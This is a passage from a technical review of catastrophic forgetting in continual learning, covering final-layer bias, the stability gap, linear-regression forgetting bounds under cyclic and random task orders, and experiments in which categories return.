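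*SS-IL* (2020) gives a toy example in which the scores of old categories keep falling because new examples outnumber stored ones. A popular remedy is to train the network to reproduce the predictions of its earlier version. The paper argues that this can preserve the imbalance and harm older categories, because those predictions already favour the earlier version's most recent phase.

The derivation also implies that categories to which the network gives a high probability on the new material should lose the most. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, tested a closely related quantity from an earlier study, the average logit of each old category on the new images before training on them begins. It correlated moderately with forgetting in the second phase of their streams, but by the third phase on Tiny-ImageNet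 the average correlation was only 0.25. Their own measures, which follow the final layer's gradients throughout a phase, predicted the ranking of categories by forgetting much better. The best predictor among them was how much the gradient from a category's few stored examples differs from the gradient its full data would give.

These networks all used replay, so they are only a loose test of the role of the starting probability. They do show that the time since a category's own phase does not fully explain how much of it is forgotten. Forgetting varied widely even though every category had the same number of stored examples. In 12% of the phases, the most affected category lost a lot of accuracy while the least affected ended slightly above its original accuracy.

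Lesort and colleagues blocked updates to absent categories with a mask that lets a training step change the final-layer weights only of categories in the current batch. The mask gives a softmax classifier some of the protection that an adaptive resonance network has by design. Training on one object in a long stream changed the weights of other categories without the mask but not with it. However, the mask doesn't stop the current categories' scores from rising, and it doesn't protect the shared layers, which Lesort and colleagues had frozen to study the final layer separately.

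### Final layer or shared layers

When the shared layers do change, the same photograph produces different features, which Lesort and colleagues call projection drift. A's weights in the final layer suited its old features, and with no examples of A in the stream, nothing adjusts them to the new features.

Drift in a network's internal activity need not cause forgetting if something keeps the output matched to it. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), a recurrent network, which processes inputs over time, learned 18 simple cognitive tasks one after another. Without replay, accuracy on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. With replay, it was almost always at least 95%, yet the activity of the hidden units kept changing. The correlation between activity patterns recorded at different points in training fell steadily as the number of tasks between them grew, reaching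 0.59 at the greatest separation.

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what the shared layers have kept. They freeze those layers, train a new final layer on the old data, and measure its accuracy. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) distinguish *shallow* forgetting, the loss of accuracy in the network's own answers, from *deep* forgetting, the loss that remains when a probe is used. They trained several networks on three image datasets with replay memories of different sizes. A small memory was enough to prevent deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took a much larger one. The gap between the two vanished only when the memory held nearly all the old data.

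The proposed explanation for the difference is that many boundaries between two categories separate a handful of stored photographs perfectly, but most of these boundaries misclassify some of the remaining photographs. The difference was much smaller when each phase had its own output layer and the network was told at test time which one to use. This setup removes competition between categories from different phases. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

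Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by attaching both the usual linear layer and a nearest-mean classifier to the same shared layers. The nearest-mean classifier averages the features of each category's images and assigns a new image to the category with the closest average. On CIFAR-100 in five phases, with 2,000 stored images, at their worst points the linear layer had lost 54% of its earlier accuracy on old categories and the nearest-mean classifier had lost 14%. Across four such benchmarks, the linear layer's drop was two to four times as large as the nearest-mean classifier's.

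Those figures make the shared layers look slightly better than they should, because this version of the nearest-mean classifier computed its averages from all the old training images, which a real incremental learner would no longer have. When it used only the stored images, the drop on CIFAR-100 was 24%, still less than half the linear layer's drop.

All these networks had some replay. Without it, the features of old categories degrade more, and Lanzillotta and colleagues derive how this depends on time. Late in training on a set of categories, the updates change the features only along the few directions that separate those categories. The researchers found that soon after a change of phase, the average features of old categories had almost no component left along these directions, as was true of categories the network had never trained on. According to the theory, the surviving part of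 these features lies in the other directions, where only weight decay acts, shrinking it by the same small proportion at every step.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, that proportion is 0.00005. About 95% of the surviving signal would be left after 1,000 steps, 61% after 10,000 and less than 1% after 100,000. In the theory, the signal doesn't shrink without weight decay, however long the category is absent. Turning off weight decay wouldn't necessarily protect old categories, though, because weight decay also limits the growth of the current categories' features, which can otherwise drown out what remains of the old ones. The result applies to networks trained for a long time on each phase, so it may not hold for short phases.

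There is also evidence that updates to the deeper layers do more harm than chance would suggest. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) finds that gradients from new material line up closely with the directions of weight change that raise the loss on old material most steeply, so the old loss rises rapidly. Updates that don't line up with these directions do little damage. The paper also argues that analyses of single-layer networks can't simply carry over to deep ones. This limitation applies to the bias calculation above.

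Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* that earlier work found changes in the shared layers had a limited effect on forgetting, while more recent analyses suggest that forgetting does occur there and is harder to detect. They used artificial data made from known features to track how a small network with replay represented each one. The features that faded most were weakly represented and shared their direction in the hidden layer with many others. Strongly represented features held up even when they overlapped. Features were also more fragile soon after they first appeared than later. If this holds for real images, a category that disappears after one brief presentation is more likely to be forgotten than one the network has had time to learn well.

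On balance, most of the lost accuracy in image classifiers with replay or pretraining shows up in the final layer. Repairing that layer could therefore recover much of the loss, but the damage may have begun elsewhere. If the shared layers shift and A's final-layer weights aren't updated to match, a probe will score well and shallow forgetting will be high, even though the change happened in the shared layers. The amount of drift also predicts forgetting poorly. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.26 between drift across the layers and test error on old tasks. But its network classified by the nearest average of stored examples, and those averages move with the features, so drift might matter more with an ordinary final layer.

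### The push when a category returns

When A returns, each of its photographs pushes A's logit up by 1 − *p*(A), where *p*(A) is the probability the network gives A for that photograph. The downward pushes on the other categories add up to the same amount. That total is 0.05 if *p*(A) is still 95%, but 0.90, or 18 times as large, if it has fallen to 10%. The signal passed back into the shared layers is these pushes multiplied by the final layer's weights, so it generally grows as well. A's return should therefore be more disruptive after a long gap than after a short one.

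The downward push on each of the other categories equals the probability the network gives it, so most of the push falls on whichever category the network now confuses with A. Suppose the network classifies a photograph of B well, with probabilities of 0.02 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.08 for C. After a short gap, a photograph of A might get probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. One training step on it, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a feature dot product of 1, would lower the probability of B on B's photograph from 0.9000 to 0.8996 through the final layer. After a long gap, the photograph of A might get 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, and the same step would lower the probability of B to 0.892. This drop is about 21 times as large, slightly more than the 18-fold increase in the push, because a larger share of the push now falls on B.

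This is a derivation, and the opposite result is possible because the harm to B depends on the product of the two photographs' features as well as on the push. If A's features have lost their component along the directions that distinguish the current categories, as Lanzillotta and colleagues found after a change of phase, they may overlap less with B's. A large push would then do little harm in the final layer.

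The closest experiments introduce new categories instead of returning ones. A new category is arguably the limiting case of a very long gap, since its *p*(A) starts near zero. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2022) tracked the features of old categories as new ones arrived in a stream with replay. The new photographs' features tended to fall close to, or between, the clusters of old categories. Instead of moving the new features away, training sharply shifted those of the old categories within a few steps, and accuracy on the old categories dropped. This counts against the idea that a return would do less damage when there is little overlap, at least for categories the network has never learned.

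Their remedy was the masked loss that *Beyond Class Marginals* later used. For incoming images, the softmax includes only the categories in the current batch, so new examples can't push down the scores of absent categories. For stored images, it still includes all categories. On CIFAR-10 split into five phases, without randomly altered copies of the images, final accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.6% with the smallest replay memory and from 38.7% to 52.2% with the largest. Most of the gain remained when the phases blended gradually into each other.

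Not all the pressure between categories is harmful, though. Caccia and colleagues also tested the approach of *SS-IL*, which separates old and new categories in the replay loss too, and found that the network then had trouble learning the current categories. In the extreme case, a batch contains only A, so A is the only category in the masked softmax. Its probability is then 1 whatever its logit, the push is zero, and the network learns nothing from A's incoming photographs. It has to learn A from replay, after those photographs have entered the memory.

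### The stability gap

Most experiments test a network only at the end of each phase, so they miss changes in accuracy during the phase. De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step and found that accuracy on earlier material drops sharply when a new phase starts, then partly or fully recovers. They named this the stability gap, which is unrelated to the gap between two presentations. One of their streams divided 100 image categories into 20 phases, with replay. The network's final average accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy it fell to on earlier phases averaged 0.5%. Testing only every 1,000 steps would have put that low point at 3.6%.

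They explain the drop by an imbalance between the gradients from the new material and from replay. By the end of a phase, the network fits its stored examples almost perfectly, so the replay gradient is close to zero, and the first steps of the next phase follow the new material almost alone. The replay gradient grows only after these steps have damaged the old knowledge, and the network then relearns what it lost. Measurements on handwritten digits showed that the replay gradient starts near zero. The same reasoning applies to elastic weight consolidation, whose penalty has no gradient until the weights have moved, and De Lange and colleagues found a stability gap there too.

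Their account is consistent with the algebra of the return. If A comes back after a short gap, its push is as weak as the replay gradient, and little should happen. After a long gap, its push is strong while the replay gradient still starts near zero, so the other categories should fall further before replay pulls them back. These experiments didn't test that prediction, since none varied how long a known category had been away.

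One experiment does, in effect, vary the strength of the initial push. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on all ten digits, then on the same digits rotated by a fixed angle, then on digits rotated by the same angle again, with 1,000 stored examples. Accuracy on earlier phases fell to an average low of 94.3% with 10° rotations and 69.2% with 80° rotations. Final average accuracy was only 6.6 points lower with 80° rotations, so the temporary damage grew far more than the lasting damage. The network presumably still gives the right answer a high probability when a digit is turned by 10°, which produces a weak push, but often gives it a low probability at 80°, which produces a stronger one.

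Other results suggest that the push from new examples is only part of the explanation. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), performance on the first phase dropped severely at the start of later phases even though the network replayed all the earlier data. Better replay therefore can't remove the stability gap, because the gap comes partly from the route training takes between two good sets of weights. Łapacz and colleagues cite work that found the drop even when successive phases drew their data from the same distribution. In that case the new examples should hardly be surprising, so their push should be weak.

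Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same drop and recovery in agents that learn from rewards. Some of their algorithms train a network to estimate future reward, which doesn't involve choosing a category through a softmax, so the softmax pushes can't be the general cause.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that gradually changes the weight of each training example as it moves from the current data into the replay memory. On CIFAR-10 in five phases, this made the temporary drop substantially smaller than an abrupt switch did. By the same reasoning, a returning category might do less harm if the first batches contained only a few of its examples, though the designer does not control this in natural repetition.

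The recovery in these experiments depends on something that protects the old material, usually replay. In a stream with natural repetition and no replay, A's return lowers the model's performance on other categories. Performance on those absent from that phase stays low until the stream presents them again, because the model has no examples of them to train on.

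## How forgetting depends on the gap in linear models

Nobody can calculate from first principles how much of a category a deep network will forget over a given absence, because several kinds of drift happen at once, but the calculation is possible for a simple enough model. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) train a linear model on a sequence of tasks and prove how much of the earlier tasks it can forget. Their example is a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car, which is trained in one country until it works well there, then in the next, and may later return to an earlier one. Below, a task is a fixed set of examples, and a phase is one round of training on a task.

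### Each phase as a projection

A linear model's prediction, like a single logit, is a weighted sum of its input features. Suppose the model has two weights, and task A is a single example with features (0, 1) and correct answer 0. The model gets this example right whenever the second weight is 0, whatever the first one is. On a graph with the first weight on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the weight settings that solve A perfectly form a horizontal line, called A's solution set. Evron and colleagues assume that every task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so each task has many perfect settings. They also assume that at least one setting, the shared solution, is perfect for all the tasks.

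Training lowers the squared error by gradient steps. The gradient for an example is a multiple of its feature list, so every step on A moves the weights along the direction (0, 1), at right angles to A's line. If training continues until the error is zero, the weights end at the point on the line nearest to where they started, which is called their projection onto the line. The same holds with thousands of weights, where the solution sets have more dimensions.

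Suppose the weights start at (0, 0), the shared solution is (1, 0), and B's solution set is a line through (1, 0) at 45° to A's. Training alternates between the two tasks:

| Phase | Task | Weights afterwards | Squared error on A | Squared distance to the shared solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | A | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | B | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

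Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the squared error of the current weights on the tasks trained so far, averaged over the phases so far. After phase 2 the error is 0.25 on A and 0 on B, so forgetting is 0.125. They scale the problem so that the weights start within a distance of 1 of the shared solution and the error on a task never exceeds the squared distance to its solution set. Forgetting then lies between 0 and 1.

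By Pythagoras's theorem, each phase reduces the squared distance to the shared solution by the square of the distance the weights move. In phase 2 the weights move by √0.5, and the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.5. So no phase can take the weights further from the shared solution, and the squared lengths of the moves over a whole stream add up to at most 1.

### The angle between two tasks

For two alternating tasks, with *θ* the angle between their solution sets and *k* an even number of phases, the worst-case forgetting is

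*F* = ½ (cos²*θ*)^(*k*−1) (1 − cos²*θ*).

In the worst case, the first phase makes no progress, as in the table above. Each later phase multiplies the distance to the shared solution by cos *θ*, so the squared distance after *k* phases is (cos²*θ*)^(*k*−1). The error on A is a fraction 1 − cos²*θ* of this, and averaging it with the zero error on B halves it. When the solution sets have more dimensions, two tasks have several such angles, and the angle that gives the largest average error determines the worst case.

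| Angle | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.0146 | 0.0138 | 0.0084 | 0.0007 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.031 | under 0.000001 | about 0 |
| 80° | 0.0146 | 0.00001 | about 0 | about 0 |

Tasks at 10° to each other are similar, meaning that weights close to one solution set tend to be close to the other. Training on B therefore causes little forgetting of A, but it also makes little progress towards the shared solution, so this forgetting persists through many returns to A. At 80°, forgetting is equally small after one phase on each task, and the first return to A removes almost all of it. Forgetting is greatest at 45° after two phases, 13° after 20 and 6° after 100. Even at the worst angle, forgetting falls to roughly 1/(2e(*k* − 1)) after *k* phases.

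An earlier analysis concluded that similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues trace their disagreement with it to a loose bound in that analysis. Their model does forget similar tasks more than dissimilar ones, but only after the tasks have returned several times.

### Streams in which no task returns

If each task appears only once, the model can forget almost everything. In the worst case, forgetting after *k* tasks is at least 1 − *c*/√*k* for some constant *c*.

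In a simple version of the construction, each task's solution set is a line through the shared solution, rotated a further 1° from the previous task's line. Each phase multiplies the distance to the shared solution by cos 1°, so after ninety phases the weights are still at 0.986 of their original distance. Their direction from the shared solution is then at right angles to the first line, and the squared error on the first task is 0.97. A single jump of 90° would have taken the weights to the shared solution and left no error on either task.

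The model only partly forgets the tasks halfway through the turn, so Evron and colleagues place most of the tasks close to the first one. If 910 nearly identical tasks come before the 90 that turn, average forgetting over all 1,000 is about 0.93. Gradual change can therefore cause more forgetting than abrupt change in this model, because each small step barely moves the weights closer to the shared solution.

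If the first task returns after the ninety-degree turn, the weights are at right angles to its line, so the projection takes them exactly to the shared solution and the model can never forget anything again. In the softmax classifier of the previous section, by contrast, a strong push from a returning category could harm the others. A return in the linear model may temporarily raise the error on a particular task, but every large correction reduces the remaining distance to the shared solution, which limits all later forgetting.

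The limit applies to any task and any schedule. When A returns, its error is at most the square of the distance that the weights then move, and these squares add up to at most 1. If A returns *n* times, its error at the start of those returns therefore averages at most 1/*n*, however long the gaps were and whatever the model trained on in between. A single long gap can still cause a large error, but this can't happen many times.

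### Cycles and random orders

The 1/*n* limit concerns a task at the moment it comes back. Forgetting also counts the tasks that are still absent, and for these the order matters. Suppose *T* tasks appear in a fixed cycle, as the conditions for a pedestrian detector do from morning to night. Every gap is then the same, with *T* − 1 other phases between one presentation of a task and the next. For three or more tasks and more than *T* cycles, Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting after *k* phases is

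- at least *T*²/(24e*k*), and
- at most the smaller of *T*²/√*k* and *T*²(*d* − *r*)/(2*k*),

where *d* is the number of weights and *r* is the largest number of independent examples in any task.

For ten tasks and 1,000 phases, the lower limit is 0.0015. The first upper limit is 3.2, which is useless because forgetting can't exceed 1. The second is 0.05 if *d* − *r* is 1, but it is also useless once *d* − *r* reaches 20. Swartworth, Needell and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting*, proved an upper limit proportional to *T*³/*k* for any number of weights. The best upper and lower limits still differ by a factor proportional to *T*.

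In random order, each of the *T* tasks is equally likely in every phase, so the gaps are uneven. With ten tasks, the average gap is nine phases, but a stream of 1,000 phases has about five gaps of fifty phases or more. Even so, Evron and colleagues prove a limit on expected forgetting that does not include *T*. Expected forgetting is at most 9(*d* − *r*)/*k*, where *r* is now the average number of independent examples per task.

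They compare cyclic and random order on 128 tasks with one example each, using a model with two weights. After 25,600 phases, or 200 cycles, worst-case forgetting is at least 0.0098 in cyclic order and at most 0.00035 on average in random order. Random order also led to less forgetting in their simulation. Regular gaps therefore don't guarantee less forgetting than irregular ones with the same average. This is probably because a fixed cycle can put similar tasks next to each other every time, as in the slow turn above. A random order often jumps between dissimilar tasks, which moves the weights a long way towards the shared solution.

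### Gap length and the number of tasks

The factor *T*² doesn't reflect the length of the gaps alone, because a longer cycle also has more tasks to satisfy and, for a given number of phases, presents each task less often. If each task appears *m* times, then *k* = *mT* and the lower limit becomes *T*/(24e*m*). With *m* fixed, this limit grows in proportion to *T*, but the number of tasks and the gap still grow together, so these formulas can't separate their effects. Experiments that limit the gap in replay without changing its frequency can.

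In the projection model, how much the model forgets A during a gap depends on which other tasks it trains on and in what order. The number of training steps doesn't matter, since every phase runs until the error is zero. If the model trains on A and then on B, further phases on B change nothing, because the weights are already in B's solution set. If B and C alternate while A is absent, the weights approach a point that solves both, so the error on A settles at a fixed level. In the softmax classifier, by contrast, the bias of an absent category kept falling for as long as the category was absent, though ever more slowly.

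### Why random order works without returns

The 2022 results left open whether a model forgets little on a random stream because the order is random or because tasks repeat. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) answered this in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* by studying a random order in which no task appears twice. They prove that expected forgetting after *k* tasks is at most the smaller of 7/(*k* − 1)^¼ and (*d* − *r* + 1)/(*k* − 1), so it tends to zero as the stream gets longer, even without repeated tasks.

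The explanation starts with the Pythagorean theorem, which implies that the squared moves add up to at most 1. Over *k* phases, the average error on a task when it arrives is therefore at most 1/*k*. This holds for every order, including the slow turn, where each new task is easy but the old ones are forgotten. In a random order, however, the next task is of the same kind as the earlier ones, so weights that do well on it probably also do well on most of them.

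The argument only shows that the weights are good on average over the stream, but forgetting depends on the weights at the end. Researchers have improved the proven rate for the final weights in several steps. For streams in which tasks may repeat, the 2025 paper proved a rate of 1/*k*^¼ that doesn't depend on the number of weights. Later work reached 1/√*k*, and Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, reached 1/*k*^¾. The same two researchers then used AI models to prove the best possible rate, 1/*k*. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give a simpler proof and use it to derive a limit of 10/*k* on expected forgetting.

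These later papers count half the squared error, so total forgetting is 0.5 on their scale, and their 10/*k* corresponds to 20/*k* on the scale used above. Schliserman and Koren's limit falls below 0.5 after 20 phases, however large the model. In the version without repeats, the limit is 7/(*k* − 1)^¼, which falls below 0.5 only after about 38,000 tasks. Schliserman and Koren's result also covers many streams in which no task returns, because they draw each task independently from a population that may be infinite.

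The 2025 paper points out that many popular benchmarks for incremental learning split a dataset at random or apply random changes to it, so a long enough stream may reduce forgetting by itself, and an experimenter could wrongly credit the method being tested. Real environments often change gradually, which is closer to the slow turn than to a random order.

### Similar tasks in two-layer networks

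In the two-task formula, forgetting after one phase on each task is greatest when the angle between the tasks is 45°, halfway between identical and unrelated. Experiments with neural networks had found the same pattern. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation in terms of hidden units.

They train a "student" network to imitate two fixed "teacher" networks, one after the other. Each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student has enough capacity for both. It also has separate output weights for each teacher. While it learns from the first teacher, one of its hidden units specialises and the other stays almost inactive. What happens next depends on how similar the teachers are:

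- If the second teacher is almost the same as the first, the student reuses the specialised unit, which hardly has to change.
- If the second is unrelated, the student mostly recruits the idle unit and leaves the specialised one nearly intact.
- If the similarity is intermediate, it does some of both. The specialised unit is useful enough to attract training but has to move to suit the new teacher, and this damages what it did for the old one.

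The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that it is tempting to treat everything as a nail if your only tool is a hammer. Lee and colleagues found supporting evidence in image classification, where they controlled the similarity between tasks by blending images from two datasets. They also found that interleaving the tasks works very well when they are nearly identical or unrelated, but can do worse than a penalty that protects weights when their similarity is intermediate.

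The agreement with the linear model is encouraging, but it arises partly because the two studies use the word "similar" for different things. Evron and colleagues' two tasks have different inputs and share one correct rule, whereas the two teachers have the same kind of inputs but follow different rules. Neither study shows how similarity affects forgetting in a nonlinear network after many returns, when the linear model predicts that similar tasks become the harder case.

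### When replaying an old example does harm

Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) show in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* that a partial return, in which only some of the old examples come back, can increase forgetting even when the data contain no errors and one solution fits everything. This can happen even if a full return always brings the weights closer to the shared solution.

Their basic case has only three examples, with *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the first task and *x*₃ in the second. The features of *x*₁ and *x*₃ don't overlap, but *x*₂ overlaps with both. For example, let *x*₁ = (1, 0, 0), *x*₂ = (0.6, 0.7, 0.39) and *x*₃ = (0, 1, 0), with correct answers 0, 0 and −0.48. The weights start at zero, so the model already gets the first task right.

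Without replay, training on *x*₃ moves the weights to (0, −0.48, 0). The prediction for *x*₁ is still correct, and the squared error on *x*₂ is 0.113. If the model replays *x*₂ while it learns *x*₃, it must cancel the second weight's effect on *x*₂ by raising the other two weights, and the weights end at (0.394, −0.48, 0.256). The prediction for *x*₂ is then correct, but the squared error on *x*₁ rises to 0.155, which is larger than the error that replay removed.

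Mahdaviyeh and colleagues then make the harm arbitrarily large by repeating *x*₁. Suppose a stream has 99 old tasks that all contain *x*₁, and only one also contains *x*₂. Without replay, forgetting occurs on only one old task, so the average over all 99 is about 0.001. Replaying *x*₂ causes forgetting on every old task and raises the average to 0.155.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also construct pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. The angle between the two tasks is very small, so the model forgets little without replay. The replayed examples add constraints to the second phase, which shift the effective angle towards 45°, where a single exchange causes the most forgetting. If the smallest angle between the tasks is more than 45°, replay can't increase forgetting, averaged over random shared solutions.

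The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. When the network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped. When it learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two stored examples made forgetting worse, and replay helped only with four or more. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suspect that 0 and 6 look so alike that the boundary between them is sensitive to which examples are replayed.

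This is a warning about very small samples more than about replay in general. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that keeping a language model's predictions on earlier kinds of text fixed, using text the model generated itself, eliminated forgetting in a toy sequence of tasks and greatly reduced it in more realistic training. Forgetting could still occur, depending on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates. The three-example case still matters for natural repetition, because an environment may bring back only one unrepresentative part of an old category.

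### Conflicting tasks and short phases

The guarantees depend on the assumption that one setting of the weights suits every task. If one task requires the answer 0 for some input and another requires 1 for the same input, the squared error on the task not just trained will be 1 after every phase, however often both return. Evron and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the assumption excludes cases in which forgetting is *beneficial* because the new task contradicts the old one. They consider the assumption reasonable for models with far more weights than examples.

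*Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) drops the assumption and gives each task its own correct weights, but assumes random features. In that setting, a greater difference between two tasks doesn't always cause more forgetting, and in some special cases the best order alternates dissimilar tasks.

Training to zero error is also unrealistic for a robot that sees each image once. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, study a learner that makes a single pass through each task's *n* examples, without a shared solution. They measure forgetting by how far the weights have moved from each old task's best setting. For losses that curve upwards by at least a minimum amount *μ* in every direction, their upper limit on forgetting depends on

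*q* = 4(1 − *γμ*)^*n*,

where *γ* is the learning rate. If *q* is below 1, the part of the limit that depends on differences between tasks is smallest when similar tasks are far apart. If *q* is above 1, or if the loss has no minimum curvature, it is smallest when they are close together. With *γμ* = 0.001, the advice changes at about 1,386 examples per task. The exact threshold shouldn't be taken literally, because the factor 4 comes from an inequality in the proof and has nothing to do with how the learner behaves.

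The experiments used a small network and six tasks, two of which had the same categories but different images, so the second was in effect a return. Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 23.6% when these two tasks were adjacent, 23.2% with two other tasks between them, and 21.7% with four. Accuracy on scrambled handwritten digits fell in the same order, from 75.4% to 73.6%. The longer gap may not be the cause of these slight drops, because moving the return to the end of the stream also puts each of the four other tasks one phase further from the test.

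More examples per task also lowered accuracy, from 72.5% with 1,500 to 57.9% with 5,000 on the scrambled digits. In the projection model, extra training within a phase does no further harm once the error is zero. In a network that makes one pass, longer phases improve learning of the newest task, but the network also takes more steps on other material after each old task last appears.

### Beyond linear regression

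Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, which is the usual argument for applying these results to deep learning. In narrower networks, the shared layers learn new features, so the solution sets move between phases. A language model that trains on documents in a fixed cycle can start to recover from forgetting a document before seeing it again. A worst-case limit is consistent with this effect but doesn't predict it.

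The results also extend from predicting numbers to choosing between two categories. A classifier's loss never reaches zero, so *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) adds a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Each phase is then equivalent to a projection onto the set of weights that separate the task's two categories with some margin. When tasks repeat in a cycle, the upper bound on forgetting is 2*T*²/√*k*, close to the one for regression. When tasks come in random order, Schliserman and Koren prove an upper bound that falls almost as fast as 1/*k*.

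Protective penalties carry over less well from regression to classification. Elastic weight consolidation approximates a penalty that, in its full form, completely prevents forgetting in linear regression but not in linear classification. None of these theorems covers a softmax over many categories.

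## Experiments in which categories return

In the linear model, forgetting shrinks as tasks keep returning, however long the gaps are. Image classifiers that choose among many categories show a similar trend, though often only after dozens of returns. The effect of gap length is much less clear from the experiments, because nearly all of them changed something else at the same time.

In random streams, it is hard to change how often a category appears without also changing the gap between its appearances. Suppose a stream has *T* phases and a category appears in each phase with probability *p*. It then appears about *pT* times, with a mean gap of 1/*p* phases, counting a return in the very next phase as a gap of 1. Over 500 phases, lowering *p* from 0.2 to 0.05 cuts the number of appearances from about 100 to 25 and increases the mean gap from 5 phases to 20. Lengthening the stream adds appearances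 without changing the mean gap.

### Two hundred toys

Infants handle the same few toys over and over. Stojanov, Mishra and colleagues imitated this with 3D models of 200 toys in *Incremental Object Learning from Contiguous Views* (2019). Each exposure was a 100-frame clip of one toy turning in front of a cluttered background. A 34-layer network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, trained on one exposure at a time. Most of the methods they compared also kept a replay memory of 600 images, or three per toy by the end.

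When each toy appeared once, accuracy on the toys seen so far declined over the stream with every method tested. The researchers then ran a stream of 2,000 exposures in random order, ten per toy. Accuracy again fell at first but later climbed, and the better methods ended close to the accuracy of a network trained on all the toys at once. One method was among the best without distillation, a technique that trains the network to reproduce its own earlier predictions, but failed to improve with it.

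In a stream of 50 toys with ten exposures each, the researchers varied the memory from 900 stored images down to 50, one per toy. A method that classifies by the nearest average of stored examples came close to ordinary training at every memory size. A method that uses the final layer also kept improving but fell short when the memory was small. This fits the evidence that most forgetting in pretrained networks shows up in the final layer.

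The comparison changed both how often a toy appeared and the gap between its appearances. A toy with one exposure never returns, while ten exposures placed at random among 2,000 are about 180 exposures apart on average. Replay also kept every toy in training between its returns. Cossu and colleagues describe a later study by Thai and others that did not use replay. Its networks learned tasks without labels, such as reconstructing an input, and repeated exposures alone were enough for them to match joint training, which is ordinary shuffled training on all the data.

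### Is a return just more data?

An obvious objection to the toy experiment is that a network should do better with ten times the data, whatever the timing. Ten exposures per toy supplied ten times as many images as one, all of them new to the network because the program rendered every frame afresh.

Stojanov and colleagues tested repeated exposure to 20 categories of real photographs from CIFAR. Each category appeared 50 times, and each time the network trained on 100 of the category's 500 images. Accuracy rose more slowly once the network had trained on every image, so some of the earlier improvement probably came from new images.

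But extra data does little to keep a network from forgetting a category that never returns. French's network lost an association as quickly after a thousand training trials as after a hundred. A cleaner way to rule out the effect of extra data is to fix the number of images per category and change only how they are spread over the stream. Cossu and colleagues proposed dividing a category's images equally among the phases in which it appears, so a category with 100 images that appears in four phases has 25 in each.

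Hemati and colleagues turned the idea into a slot-based stream generator in 2023. It takes a dataset, a number of phases *N* and a number of slots per phase *K*.

1. It divides the dataset into *N* × *K* slots, each holding images of a single category.
2. It assigns *K* slots at random to each phase, without reusing any.
3. The network trains on the phases in order, so it meets every image in exactly one phase.

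At the lowest value of *K*, each category fills one slot and the stream is class-incremental. When *K* equals the number of categories, every category appears in every phase. The table gives the calculations for CIFAR-100 in ten phases. Each phase has 5,000 images regardless of *K*. The calculations assume that a category's slots are in different phases, chosen at random.

| Categories per phase (*K*) | Phases in which a category appears | Images of it in each of those phases | Mean gap, in phases | Mean retention interval, in phases |
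|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 500 | No return | 4.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 250 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5 | 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 0 |

Hemati and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on such streams from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Replay far outperformed the other methods in the class-incremental streams. Its lead shrank as *K* rose, although the other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. Distillation caught up fastest and overtook replay on Tiny-ImageNet. Elastic weight consolidation helped only with a weak penalty, and a strong one reduced accuracy to that of training without any protection against forgetting.

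So returns help even when they add no images, but this doesn't show that spacing is the cause. As *K* rises, each phase also contains more categories, so the network gets more direct practice at telling them apart, and the last images of each category arrive closer to the test. Either of these changes seems at least as plausible an explanation as spacing.

### Hundreds of random returns

Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked whether a network with no replay and no protective penalty could gain more from each return than it loses in between. In their framework, SCoLe (Scaling Continual Learning), every phase contains *C* categories drawn at random from a total of *N*, and the test always covers all *N*. The probability that a given category appears in a phase is

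1 − (1 − 1/*N*)(1 − 1/(*N* − 1)) … , with *C* factors in the product.

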